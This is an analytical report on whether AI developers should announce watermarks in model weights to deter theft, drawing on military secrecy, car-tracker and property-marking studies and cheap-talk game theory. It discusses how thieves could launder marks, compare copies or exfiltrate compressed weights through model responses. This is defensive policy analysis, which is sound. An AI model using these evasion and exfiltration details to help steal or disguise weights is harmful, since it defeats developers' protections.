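A developer might announce only that its models carry marks, or add that the marks survive fine-tuning or that every customer's copy has a different one. Such details can make theft look riskier, but some of them also help thieves. If a developer announces that every copy is different, a customer's employees learn that a leak would point to their employer, but a group of thieves also learns that it is worth getting two copies and comparing them.

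### Secret capabilities in military strategy

Governments have a similar problem with secret weapons and intelligence methods. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) discuss clandestine capabilities, which may stop working altogether once an adversary knows about them. An enemy that learns its missiles can be disabled through a weakness in their electronics may fix the weakness, whereas a new tank is still useful after the enemy has seen it. The title refers to *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but fails to tell anyone in time.

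Green and Long see a drawback in every option a government has with such a capability. If it conceals the capability, the adversary has nothing to fear. If it tells the adversary "we can find your submarines", the adversary may not believe it, just as an American general in the film dismisses the doomsday machine as a trick. If it proves the claim with a demonstration, the adversary can work out a countermeasure, making the capability useless for both fighting and deterrence.

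In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to detect. They did so after a spy ring told them about the tracking, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask how easily it could replace the capability and how easily the adversary could counter it. They give an example at each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States had good reason to hide the programme, because it would have been hard to replace and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses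 it exploited. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence communications. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have been slow to accept an expensive overhaul of their procedures and encryption. Revealing the intercepts allowed the Reagan administration to show that the Soviets were lying about the incident.

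Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, later applied the same reasoning to long peacetime rivalries. Most earlier scholars had thought that states have little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond. Their extended case study of American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War fits both predictions. But it is a single case, and it concerns when states choose to reveal capabilities, not whether revealing them deters anyone.

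Sometimes a government can show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think that the United States did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. French intelligence had obtained a dossier on the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology, and American officials apparently used it to tailor false information. The Soviets learned that stealth was real and improving, but they did not learn enough to defeat it, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering it. This is consistent with a successful deception, but the Soviets might have struggled to counter stealth even with accurate information.

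The naval strategist Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, criticised the 2020 article for treating the choice as either concealing or revealing. He sees a capability as the ability to do something, such as hitting a ship from a given distance, and a navy can advertise that ability while withholding the technical data. It is hard to judge how much to reveal. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly, or not at all, because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. He also notes that looks matter. Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and seemed invincible, while the better American ships stored missiles inside the hull and seemed unimpressive.

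### Applying the two tests to marks

None of these writers discusses AI models, so applying their tests to marks is an inference.

If a marking scheme leaks, the developer can easily use a different one in models it has not released yet. The watermark that Brown and colleagues designed, for example, takes a fraction of a second to compute. But the developer cannot replace the marks in a copy that a thief already holds, so the sensible precaution is to put several unrelated marks in each model. The developer could then use one openly to name a culprit, as the United States did with its intercepts in 1983, and keep the others in reserve.

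Some kinds of mark are easier for a thief to counter than others. Most marks read from a model's answers resemble CANOPY WING, in that a thief who knows the scheme can use software to suppress the replies that reveal the mark, without changing the weights. Some fingerprints computed from the weights seem much harder to counter, since the attacks tried in *SELF* damaged the model more than the fingerprint. Even then, a thief has an advantage over the Soviet armed forces, who had to quieten a fleet of submarines or retrain a large organisation, because a thief only has to alter one file once and can do it in private.

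Announcing a mark without describing it reveals less to a thief than demonstrating it would. A thief who knows only that some mark exists has to guard against both inserted and intrinsic marks, in the weights and in the answers, and every precaution takes time and may make the model worse. Knowing the details can help the thief a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with LLMPrint, most stolen models escaped recognition only once the thief knew the settings as well as the general method.

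A developer could publish how much fine-tuning a mark survives without revealing how the mark works, much as the Americans showed what stealth could do without explaining it. The Americans also spread false information, but a developer could do this honestly. A thief would still have to take the results on trust. Lying about the method would be a form of bluff, and it would also mislead customers and regulators, who read the same statements as thieves.

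Secrecy also causes problems inside an organisation. Green and Long report that players in classified war games often know nothing about secret weapons except that they supposedly work, and that one wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". If only a few of a developer's staff know about its marks, an employee who finds a suspicious model online may not realise that anyone can check it. Holmes's worry about unpractised weapons applies too. If nobody has rehearsed the check on a copy that a colleague has tried hard to launder, the developer may learn only after a theft that its mark is useless. Silent marking makes both problems worse, because outside experts cannot offer to test a mark they have never heard of.

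Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* treats what capability to reveal, and how and when to reveal it, as one decision. A developer could keep a scheme secret while its model is valuable and publish it once the model is obsolete. Thieves would then have proof that the developer's past claims were true, and only the marks in old copies would be exposed. This works only if newer models use a different scheme.

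An announcement might also suggest that the developer's other defences are poor. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use formal models and historical cases to explain why states reveal secret capabilities in a crisis. One reason is to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A thief could similarly take talk of tracing stolen weights to mean that the weights are easy to steal.

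### When an announcement works as a warning

Thieves learn from an announcement that they may be caught, and also that they should take precautions. Which effect is larger depends on what the precautions cost, as a small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows, again with invented numbers.

Suppose that a thief values the weights at *B* = 100, gives the mark an even chance of surviving if they leave the copy alone (*s* = 0.5), and puts the chance that somebody checks the copy and that others act on the match at *c* × *a* = 0.24. The thief can also launder the copy. This costs *K*, which covers computing power, time and any loss of quality, and it cuts *s* to 0.1. The thief's average gain is then:

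- 100 − *m* × 0.5 × 0.24 × *L* for stealing the model and leaving it alone;
- 100 − *K* − *m* × 0.1 × 0.24 × *L* for stealing and laundering it;
- zero for not stealing it.

The announcement raises the thief's estimate of the probability that the model carries a mark (*m*) from 0.3 to 0.9.

| Loss if traced and cost of laundering | *m* | Gain if left alone | Gain if laundered | What the thief does |
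|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 600, *K* = 30 | 0.3 | 78.4 | 65.7 | Steals, leaves it alone |
| | 0.9 | 35.2 | 57.0 | Steals and launders |
| *L* = 2,000, *K* = 80 | 0.3 | 28.0 | 5.6 | Steals, leaves it alone |
| | 0.9 | −116.0 | −23.2 | Does not steal |
| *L* = 2,000, *K* = 30 | 0.3 | 28.0 | 55.6 | Steals and launders |
| | 0.9 | −116.0 | 26.8 | Steals and launders |

In the first pair of rows, the announcement backfires. The thief steals the model either way, but the announcement makes it worthwhile to launder the copy. If the thief's estimates are right, the chance of tracing a marked copy falls from 12 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

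In the second pair, the same announcement prevents the theft. Leaving the copy unlaundered is now far too risky, and laundering it costs so much that the thief would still lose on average.

The last pair has the same large loss but cheap laundering, and the theft goes ahead, so a severe penalty is not enough. With *L* = 2,000 and *m* = 0.9, the announcement deters this thief only if laundering costs more than about 57, over half of what the weights are worth to them. With *L* = 600, the announcement fails whatever laundering costs, because the theft is worthwhile even without it. Once the penalty is large enough to make an unlaundered theft unattractive, whether the thief gives up or launders the copy depends on the cost of laundering.

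This is a reason to keep the scheme secret even after announcing the mark. A thief who has to launder against every kind of mark faces a higher *K* than one who knows which scheme to target. Secrecy also leaves the thief unsure whether the laundering worked. If the thief in the last pair of rows thought a laundered mark had a 30 per cent chance of surviving, instead of 10 per cent, the average gain from stealing and laundering would drop from 26.8 to −59.6, and the announcement would deter them after all.

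Thieves also differ in how much they want the weights. With everything else as in the first pair of rows, a thief who values the model at only 40 would gain 18.4 by stealing it before the announcement. Afterwards, the thief would lose about 3 even by laundering it, and so would not steal it. The announcement therefore deters the less interested thieves but makes the keener ones more careful, so it is a poor choice if the developer mainly fears the keener ones.

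But the most careful thieves may suspect marks without being told. With *L* = 600 and *K* = 30, laundering is worthwhile once *m* passes about 0.52. A thief who already suspects marks that strongly will launder whatever the developer says, and the developer then loses nothing by announcing them. Staying silent helps most against thieves who haven't thought about marks.

All this assumes that thieves believe the announcement and weigh their decisions carefully. Car owners and police forces have faced a similar choice with hidden trackers and marked property, and there is evidence of how thieves responded.

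### The miqu leak

The public learned of the watermark in Mistral's leaked model only after the theft. According to VentureBeat, the files appeared on Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. People soon guessed their origin without using a watermark. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, it performed unusually well, and some took the "miqu" in its name to stand for "Mistral quantised". Some speculated that Mistral had covertly leaked the model itself, because the company was known for releasing models with little announcement. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak in a post dated 31 January, which Dataconomy reproduced.

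Mensch mentioned the watermark only in a parenthesis. He did not indicate whether it was in the weights or the answers, whether each early-access customer had a different one, or how well it would survive changes to the file. The last question had practical importance because by then somebody had already converted the quantised files back into an unquantised version, and people were looking forward to fine-tuning it.

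Mensch also did not explain how Mistral knew that the leaker worked for an early-access customer. The watermark may have identified the customer, but so might download records, a recognisable file that only one customer had received, or a confession. Mensch mentioned the watermark and the source in the same sentence but did not connect them, so his statement does not show that the watermark worked.

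The leak also brought little visible penalty. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to get the model removed, and it described Mensch's request for attribution as a joke. In the arithmetic above, a high *m* with a small *L* encourages laundering without preventing theft.

### Marks that nobody had announced

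The Llama3-V affair shows what an unannounced mark can do. On 29 May 2024, a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that handles images and text, and said its pre-training had cost only $500. Observers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had built. Yicai reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration file.

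The most striking evidence came from the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, texts written on bamboo more than two thousand years ago, during China's Warring States period. The Chinese researchers had trained MiniCPM to read them. Liu Zhiyuan, one of the researchers, told TMTPost that his team had scanned and annotated the slips word by word and had never published the data (*Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*). Llama3-V could read the slips too, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The mistakes are the better evidence, because another team might have trained a model on the same slips but would be unlikely to arrive at the same errors by chance.

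The ability to read bamboo slips in effect served as an intrinsic fingerprint, although the researchers had trained it into the model for its own sake. It worked well for recognising the copy, but it did nothing to prevent the copying because the copiers did not know about the test. The doomsday machine in the film has the same problem. The copiers also made recognition easy. MiniCPM was open source, so they had not stolen anything secret, and they published their version under their own names with little sign of having disguised it. A thief who meant to hide the model's origin would have started by changing the configuration file. Any future copier of MiniCPM also knows to remove or disguise its ability to read the slips.

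A more recent discovery suggests that models may carry marks that even their developers don't know about. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of particular chips in the published weights of six models from four Chinese companies. Training begins from random starting values, and how a chip generates them depends on its design. Unemployment Labs recovered faint remains of these values from the finished weights, then searched about six trillion combinations of chip layout and seed (the number a computer uses to generate random values) for one that would reproduce them. Chance alone should have produced a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose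 developers had said what hardware they used.

The investigation was about export controls, but the same traces could help identify a stolen model. It found, for example, that two models from Moonshot AI started from the same seed, and suggested that one might be a further-trained version of the other. A developer who kept its starting values could presumably check a suspect copy for traces of them. A thief's fine-tuning would probably not erase the traces, since they lasted through the original training, but deliberate tampering might.

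Such discoveries partly serve the same deterrent purpose as an announcement. A thief who follows the research knows that a model's origin can be detected in ways nobody has advertised, and cannot make a complete list of what to remove. But thieves also learn of one more thing to remove from each published discovery.

### What Anthropic has said about marking

The security documents of Anthropic, which develops Claude, do not make clear which policy it follows. The summary of its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists measures to protect weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, but it does not mention marks. Anthropic put the total at more than 100 security controls, so the summary covers only a small part of them.

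Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (19 October 2026 version) doesn't mention marking weights either. Anthropic states there that it has removed material from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, so the omission doesn't show whether it marks its weights. The roadmap does describe a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Its purpose is to verify the outputs of Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic does not present it as a way to recognise stolen copies.

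Anthropic has been much more open about marking Claude's text. On 12 August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that new models would add what Anthropic called "imperceptible" patterns to their writing. Two days later, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) identified the scheme as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do equally well, Claude normally chooses among them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice, and someone with the key can later check whether a text fits the pattern. Anthropic disclosed the scheme but kept the key secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

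Anthropic also explained that rewriting every word defeats the watermark. This information would help a thief, but Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with European rules on labelling AI-generated content, not to deter theft. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or an organisation. It would probably not survive the theft of the weights, since it depends on the software that picks the words. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not carry the watermark reliably when a customer changes the settings that govern word choice.

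The policy on who can use the detector would matter for weights too. Anthropic has so far opened the detector only to some businesses and to eligible organisations, such as regulators, law enforcement and researchers, but plans to widen access. A public detector for marks in weights would let anyone confirm that the marks exist, which an announcement alone cannot do. It would also let thieves keep altering a stolen copy until the detector no longer found the marks.

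## Hidden trackers and marked property: what thieves did when they knew

Car thieves in the United States and Mexico stole fewer cars once they knew that a hidden transmitter might lead the police to a stolen car. Burglars have reacted less, and less consistently, to stickers warning that a home's valuables carry invisible marks. In both cases the measure was public but its details were hidden, as they would be if an AI developer announced that it marks its model weights but kept the scheme secret. There seem to be no comparable studies of stolen AI models, so the studies of cars and homes are the closest field evidence.

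### LoJack in American cities

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a deck of cards. An installer hides it in one of about twenty places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one.

The economists Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, asked whether LoJack also protected cars that didn't have it. Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, so installing it doesn't make the owner's own car less likely to be stolen. If it deters thieves at all, it should reduce theft across the whole area.

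LoJack launched first in Massachusetts in 1986, then in South Florida in 1988, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. The staggered launches help separate its effect from national trends. A recession or a better door lock would change theft everywhere at about the same time, but any effect of LoJack should appear in a city only after it launches there. The comparison could still mislead if launches coincided with something else, such as a local police crackdown.

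The National Bureau of Economic Research published the working paper and summarised its results in *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). After LoJack arrived, car theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These before-and-after changes include the effect of anything else that happened in those cities. Ayres and Levitt estimate that every three LoJacks installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves don't seem to have switched to burglary or robbery.

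The police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60 per cent of all stolen cars, and the average loss per theft was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. But LoJack owners and their insurers received less than 10 per cent of the total benefit. The rest went to other people whose cars thieves would otherwise have stolen.

### Why a few transmitters could matter

Only about 2 per cent of cars had LoJack, so a thief taking a single car ran little risk. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, explain the effect by pointing to professionals who steal again and again. If a fraction *f* of cars have a transmitter, a thief who takes *n* cars at random picks at least one of them with probability

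1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 2 per cent, the risk is 2 per cent for one car but 87 per cent for 100 cars, which Cook and MacDonald treat as a possible year's work. The signal can also lead the police to a chop shop, where criminals take stolen cars apart to sell the pieces. Los Angeles police broke up 53 chop shops with LoJack's help. One tracked car could put a whole shop at risk, along with the thieves who supplied it.

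Even so, the estimated effect is surprisingly large. According to the economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro, who later studied LoJack in Mexico, Ayres and Levitt's figures imply that 2 per cent coverage cuts theft by 60 per cent. If every three transmitters prevent one theft a year, fitting them to 2 of every 100 cars would prevent about 0.67 thefts a year. That is a 60 per cent cut only if thieves would otherwise have taken about 1.1 of those 100 cars each year, which is possible in a city with a serious theft problem but would not be true everywhere.

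Some of the fall may reflect fewer faked thefts rather than fewer real ones. Cook and MacDonald found that in some years the police recorded up to 20 per cent more car thefts than a national survey of victims suggested, and one explanation they offer is that some owners fake thefts to collect insurance. LoJack may have discouraged these owners, since the police could trace a car that its owner had only hidden.

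Better locks are another explanation for the long decline in car theft. Claims Journal's *Massachusetts Sees Dramatic Dip in Car Thefts* (2013) reported that thefts in the state had fallen 88 per cent since the mid-1970s, and that experts credited immobilisers and vigorous policing as well as trackers. Immobilisers, which stop the engine from starting without the right electronic key, probably explain little of what Ayres and Levitt measured, because fewer than 5 per cent of new American cars had one in 1989. But they make the later decline poor evidence for LoJack. Cook and MacDonald accept the original estimate, and nobody seems to have repeated the American study with newer data. The deterrent effect is probably real, though its size is much less certain.

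### Mexico, where thieves knew which cars to avoid

In Mexico, Ford fitted free LoJack transmitters to certain new models sold in four states, which included the country's two largest metropolitan areas. The programme began with the Windstar in 2001 and grew to nine models. Dealers advertised in the local media which models had the transmitter. A thief in Guadalajara could know that a new Windstar had one, but not where it was in the car. This is close to announcing that model weights are marked without disclosing the marks.

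*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. It compared each group of cars with that group's earlier record, allowing for local trends, the age of the cars and the number sold. It didn't use the other states as a comparison group because thieves might have moved there, which would have made LoJack look more effective than it was.

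| Cars | Thefts a year before LoJack | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in LoJack states | 247 | −119 (−48%) |
| Other models in LoJack states | 3,873 | −298 (−8%), possibly chance |
| LoJack models in other states | 42 | +22 (+52%) |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (+5%), possibly chance |

Cars that the police recovered still counted as stolen, so the fall in the first row means thieves took fewer of these cars. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions of about 41 to 48 per cent. The main weakness is that only four states had the programme, so other events in one or two of them could have affected the result.

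About a fifth of the prevented thefts moved to other states, mostly nearby. Thieves there took more of the same models but not clearly more of any others, which suggests they were supplying a market for particular parts. The share that moved is uncertain. Gonzalez-Navarro's earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that most of the prevented thefts had moved to neighbouring states.

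The transmitters also deterred thieves when only some of them were working. After the first year, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the service. Only 60 per cent did, and thieves couldn't tell which ones. Thefts were 51 per cent lower in a car's first year and 44 per cent lower in its second. Thieves may not have known that the service could lapse, but if they did, a 60 per cent chance of a working transmitter deterred them almost as well as near-certainty. Similarly, if a thief already thinks a model is likely to be marked, a developer might gain little by convincing the thief that it certainly is.

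The Mexican results also suggest a limit to deterrence. Although LoJack led to the recovery of 90 per cent of stolen cars within a day and the public knew which models had it, thieves still took about half as many of those cars as before. Halving theft is a great success for a car maker, but it is much less reassuring to a developer that could suffer irreversible harm from a single theft.

A company that announces it marks its models could also displace theft. A thief who wants any capable model might steal from another company instead. One who wants a particular model might look for an unmarked copy, perhaps an old backup or one on a partner's servers, just as Mexican thieves found unprotected Fords in the next state. If thieves knew only that some developers marked their models, the deterrent effect could extend to every developer, as it did to American car owners. Each developer would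 then have less reason to pay for marking.

### Stickers and marked valuables

Police forces have long encouraged people to mark their belongings so that officers can identify stolen goods. In November 1983 the police in south Wales tried this in three villages in one valley. They visited homes, handed out free pens for writing a postcode on valuables, and gave residents stickers saying that their valuables were marked. Of 2,234 homes, 72 per cent displayed a sticker.

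*Property Marking* (Laycock, 1985) found that burglaries fell from 128 in the year before the scheme's launch to 74 in the year after. The whole fall was in homes with stickers, where burglaries dropped from 91 to 35. Burglaries at the other homes rose slightly, from 37 to 39. Before the scheme, the two groups had similar burglary rates, about 5.6 and 6.0 per 100 homes.

The marks themselves can hardly have caused this. Laycock reports that the scheme returned no stolen goods to their owners, and that police recovered no marked goods from the burglars they charged. Owners in the scheme said they had marked only four of the items stolen from their homes, two televisions and two hi-fi units. Thefts of cash, which can't usefully be marked with a postcode, also fell in the village with the most burglary. Laycock concluded that the study had tested a label as much as the marking, and that another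 label might have worked equally well if burglars believed it meant more risk. In later work she still gave publicity most of the credit.

The police publicised the scheme by calling at almost every door in the valley, and Laycock thought they had almost certainly called on the burglars too. Earlier schemes with less thorough coverage did less well. She describes an American review in which participants suffered 33 per cent fewer burglaries in Seattle and 25 per cent fewer in St Louis, but cities as a whole saw no reduction. A Swedish scheme that fewer than a third of households joined did not reduce burglary even for participants.

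Residents may have committed some of the burglaries in the Welsh figures. Many poorer households paid for gas or electricity through coin meters, and reported thefts from these meters fell from 32 to 10 in participating homes. Laycock cites an estimate that householders committed as many as 80 per cent of such thefts. She suggests that householders who had joined a burglary-prevention scheme could no longer plausibly blame a burglar. If so, a good part of the fall came from people who had heard the warning in person and whom the police could easily find.

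The study had no separate comparison area, and residents chose whether to display a sticker, so careful households may have been over-represented. Two Danish trials avoided the second problem by choosing at random which homes to offer a newer kind of mark, an invisible liquid with a code unique to each household. Both offered it to houses burgled within the previous few years.

*Do stickers indicating the use of forensic property marking prevent burglary?* (Kyvsgaard and Sorensen, 2021) followed 6,603 houses in Aarhus. Over about 15 months, burglars broke into 4.7 per cent of the houses offered the marking liquid and 6.2 per cent of the rest, according to a summary in the Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018). The difference was largest in the early months and later disappeared, possibly because burglars learned that ignoring the stickers had few consequences, though the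 ministry warns that the pattern may be a coincidence. Houses that were offered the liquid but had no stickers also had fewer burglaries than the control group, perhaps because the offer had prompted people to take other precautions.

A larger trial in North Zealand tested that explanation by sending some households only a letter of advice, which had no detectable effect. The liquid had no clear effect either. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary from an American centre for crime-policy research, gives burglary rates of 4.6 per cent for houses offered the liquid and 4.9 per cent for the control group. Only 29 per cent of the households offered the liquid put up stickers. Those that did had a burglary rate of 3.7 per cent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and these households had selected themselves.

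The trial is good evidence that offering people marking kits achieves little, but its null result can't settle whether the stickers work. Only 29 per cent of houses had stickers. If stickers cut burglary at those houses by a quarter, from 4.9 to 3.7 per cent, the rate for the whole group would fall to about 4.6 per cent, which is what the trial found. But with 4,000 houses in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of half a percentage point or more about one time in three.

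The North Zealand police got almost no use from the marks. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2022) explains that very few of the items they seized carried the liquid, very few owners had registered their codes, and the police solved few burglaries anyway. Such marks are also easy to overlook. Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council advises owners who use a hidden mark to add a visible one, so that whoever recovers the item knows to look for the hidden one.

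Signs can send thieves elsewhere even when the property has no mark or tracker. Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012), in *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, put signs picturing staring eyes above bicycle racks at three places on a university campus. Over the following year, reported thefts fell by 62 per cent at those places but rose by 65 per cent elsewhere on campus. Thieves evidently noticed the signs, and many seem to have gone to other racks.

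### Which thieves resemble car thieves

Marks in weights are more like the postcodes and the liquid than like LoJack, because they send no signal and work only if somebody finds the stolen item and examines it.

| | Car with LoJack | Marked valuables | Marked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the owner notice the theft?** | Usually, because the car is gone | Usually, because the goods are gone | Perhaps not, because the original is still there |
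| **What leads investigators to the thief?** | A radio signal | An officer who finds and checks the item | Somebody who finds and checks the model |
| **How long does the thief have to remove the device or mark?** | Often less than a day | As long as the item stays hidden | As long as the copy stays private |
| **Can the owner get the property back?** | Usually | Rarely | No, because copies may remain |

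The difference in the last row affects how severe the penalty must be to deter a thief. Gonzalez-Navarro's working paper assumes that a car thief caught through LoJack goes to jail and also loses the payment for the car. If *P* is the chance of being caught, *B* the payment and *J* the harm of jail, and the theft itself takes no money or effort, the thief is deterred when *P* × *J* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *B*. A thief who steals weights keeps them even after being traced, so under the deterrence condition given earlier the loss *L* must be greater than *B*/*P*. With *P* at 90 per cent, *J* must be greater than about 0.11 × *B*, whereas *L* must be greater than about 1.11 × *B*. The gap between the two thresholds is always exactly *B*, because LoJack deters partly by denying a caught thief the payment, which marks in weights cannot do.

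A developer can mark every copy of a model, which gives marks one advantage over LoJack in the United States. Even a first theft carries the risk that only a prolific car thief faced. But that helps only if the stolen copy comes to light, and a state service can keep it hidden by running it on its own computers. Such a service also doesn't depend on anything like a chop shop, which handles goods from many thieves and which the police can close. Its staff are unlikely to be arrested at home, so the main threat to them is diplomatic trouble or sanctions. They also have little experience to learn from, since there seems to be no public case in which a hidden mark in a model's weights led to serious punishment. Car thieves could learn from experience, because the police made arrests about three times as often when a stolen car had LoJack.

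Criminals who steal models repeatedly and sell access to them are more like professional car thieves. They have to expose the stolen models to customers, they may depend on a few resellers, and the police can arrest at least some of them. An announcement could deter them if developers checked suspicious services and prosecuted the operators. The Danish trials suggest that otherwise the effect might be small and fade within months.

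Marks are most likely to deter employees and customers with access to the weights. A developer can warn them directly, as the police did in the Welsh valley, and a mark specific to each copy would leave few suspects. The fall in meter thefts suggests that people in this position respond to such warnings, although this is Laycock's interpretation of a small number of cases. The field evidence gives a developer some reason to announce marks to people it can identify and punish, but very little reason to expect marks to deter a state.

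## How a capable thief weighs a claim it cannot check

Unlike car thieves, a state intelligence service or similarly skilled group that wants to steal a developer's weights has almost no experience to help it judge a warning. If the developer announces that it marks its models but keeps the scheme and the keys secret, the thief has to decide how much to believe a claim it cannot check.

### What a bare claim is worth

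Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listener cannot check it. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT that every game of cheap talk has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's message has nothing to do with the truth, the listener ignores it, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Babbling is the only possible result if the speaker wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is. Developers are in roughly that position, because they want thieves to stay away whether or not their models carry marks.

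Talk can be informative when the two sides want partly the same thing. In the model that founded this field, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the speaker then reveals only roughly where the truth lies. The message can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer, but a developer and a thief have few interests in common.

Real announcements are not quite free, since a false one may embarrass the developer or get it into legal trouble, so some developers without marks will stay quiet. Bayes's rule gives the value of a claim in that case. Suppose a thief thinks that 40 per cent of developers mark their models, that 90 per cent of those say so, and that 60 per cent of the others falsely say the same. After hearing the claim, the thief's belief that this developer's models carry marks should be

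(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5.

The announcement raises the thief's estimate of the chance that the developer has marks from 40 to 50 per cent. If every developer made the claim, marked or not, the estimate would stay at 40 per cent. In this example, silence changes the estimate more than the announcement does, lowering it to 14 per cent.

Cheap talk can also do harm even when it is believable. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who tells a buyer which is better. The buyer can believe this because the seller doesn't mind which one the buyer takes. The chance of a sale then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer with two equally valuable models could just as believably say which has the better marks, but the thief would then take the other one. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a theft would rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

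### Claims that marks exist and claims that they survive

A developer's claim that its models are marked is fairly easy to believe. Marking takes few resources, as the watermark from Brown and colleagues shows, so a developer that wants thieves to fear marks has little to gain by lying about them when it could simply add them. Researchers who design marks now tend to assume that thieves suspect a model is marked. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which proposes secret prompts for language models, assumes a thief who may know that the model contains a mark but not what form it takes. *HDMark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for a much simpler kind of model, assumes a thief who knows everything except the owner's key and tries to destroy the mark by retraining the model, adding noise or inserting a rival watermark.

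A thief will find it much harder to believe that the marks will survive any attempt to remove them. Many published schemes have failed under attack, including the ten that Nasery and colleagues tested, and the thief has no particular reason to think a secret one is better.

A thief may damage a mark without trying to. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who compresses a model, then smuggles its weights out of a data centre inside ordinary-looking responses. Compressing the model first means the smuggling takes days instead of months. They compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to just over one bit per weight, then trained it on a billion tokens to repair the damage. It lost only 1.6 percentage points on a standard test of knowledge. They tested their watermark only against fine-tuning, with about 800 times fewer tokens than the repair used, so nobody knows whether it would survive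 the theft they describe.

The developer may not know whether its mark would survive a theft either. Suppose that 30 per cent of marks would survive a particular thief's attempts to remove them. The developer's testers fail to remove 95 per cent of those marks, but they are less skilled than the thief and also fail to remove 70 per cent of the marks that the thief could remove. If the developer honestly claims survival whenever its testers fail, the thief's belief that the mark would survive should rise from 30 per cent to only 37 per cent. If developers also made the claim half the time when their testers had succeeded, that belief should rise to only 33 per cent. In this example the thief doubts the claim mainly because the tests are weak, and only slightly because the developer might be lying.

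A sensible thief therefore discounts *s*, the chance that the mark survives, much more than *m*, the chance that it exists. The table shows how this affects *p*, the thief's estimate of the chance of being traced and facing consequences, assuming a 0.24 chance that somebody checks the copy and others act on the match. The numbers are again invented.

| The thief's beliefs | *m* | *s* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
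| Before the announcement | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| After the announcement | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.080 |
| Certain that the mark exists | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.089 |
| Certain that the mark survives | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.216 |

Once the thief is 90 per cent sure that a mark exists, becoming certain of it would raise *p* by less than one percentage point, whereas becoming certain that the mark would survive would raise it by almost 14.

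### A model of threats that nobody can verify

In *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), Welburn, Grana and Schwindt of RAND study a similar problem in cyber conflict. They ask whether unverifiable claims about cyber weapons can deter anybody, since a state can't demonstrate such a weapon without making it useless. Green and Long found the same dilemma with other secret weapons. The paper appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Cyber deterrence with imperfect attribution and unverifiable signaling*, but the numbers below come from the 2019 working paper.

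Their game has one attacker and one defender:

1. Chance makes the defender strong or weak at retaliating. Only the defender knows which.
2. The defender says "strong" or "weak". Either statement is free, and either may be false.
3. The attacker hears this and decides whether to attack.
4. The defender sees an alarm or no alarm. An attack makes the alarm more likely, but the alarm can miss attacks and go off without one.
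5. The defender decides whether to retaliate.

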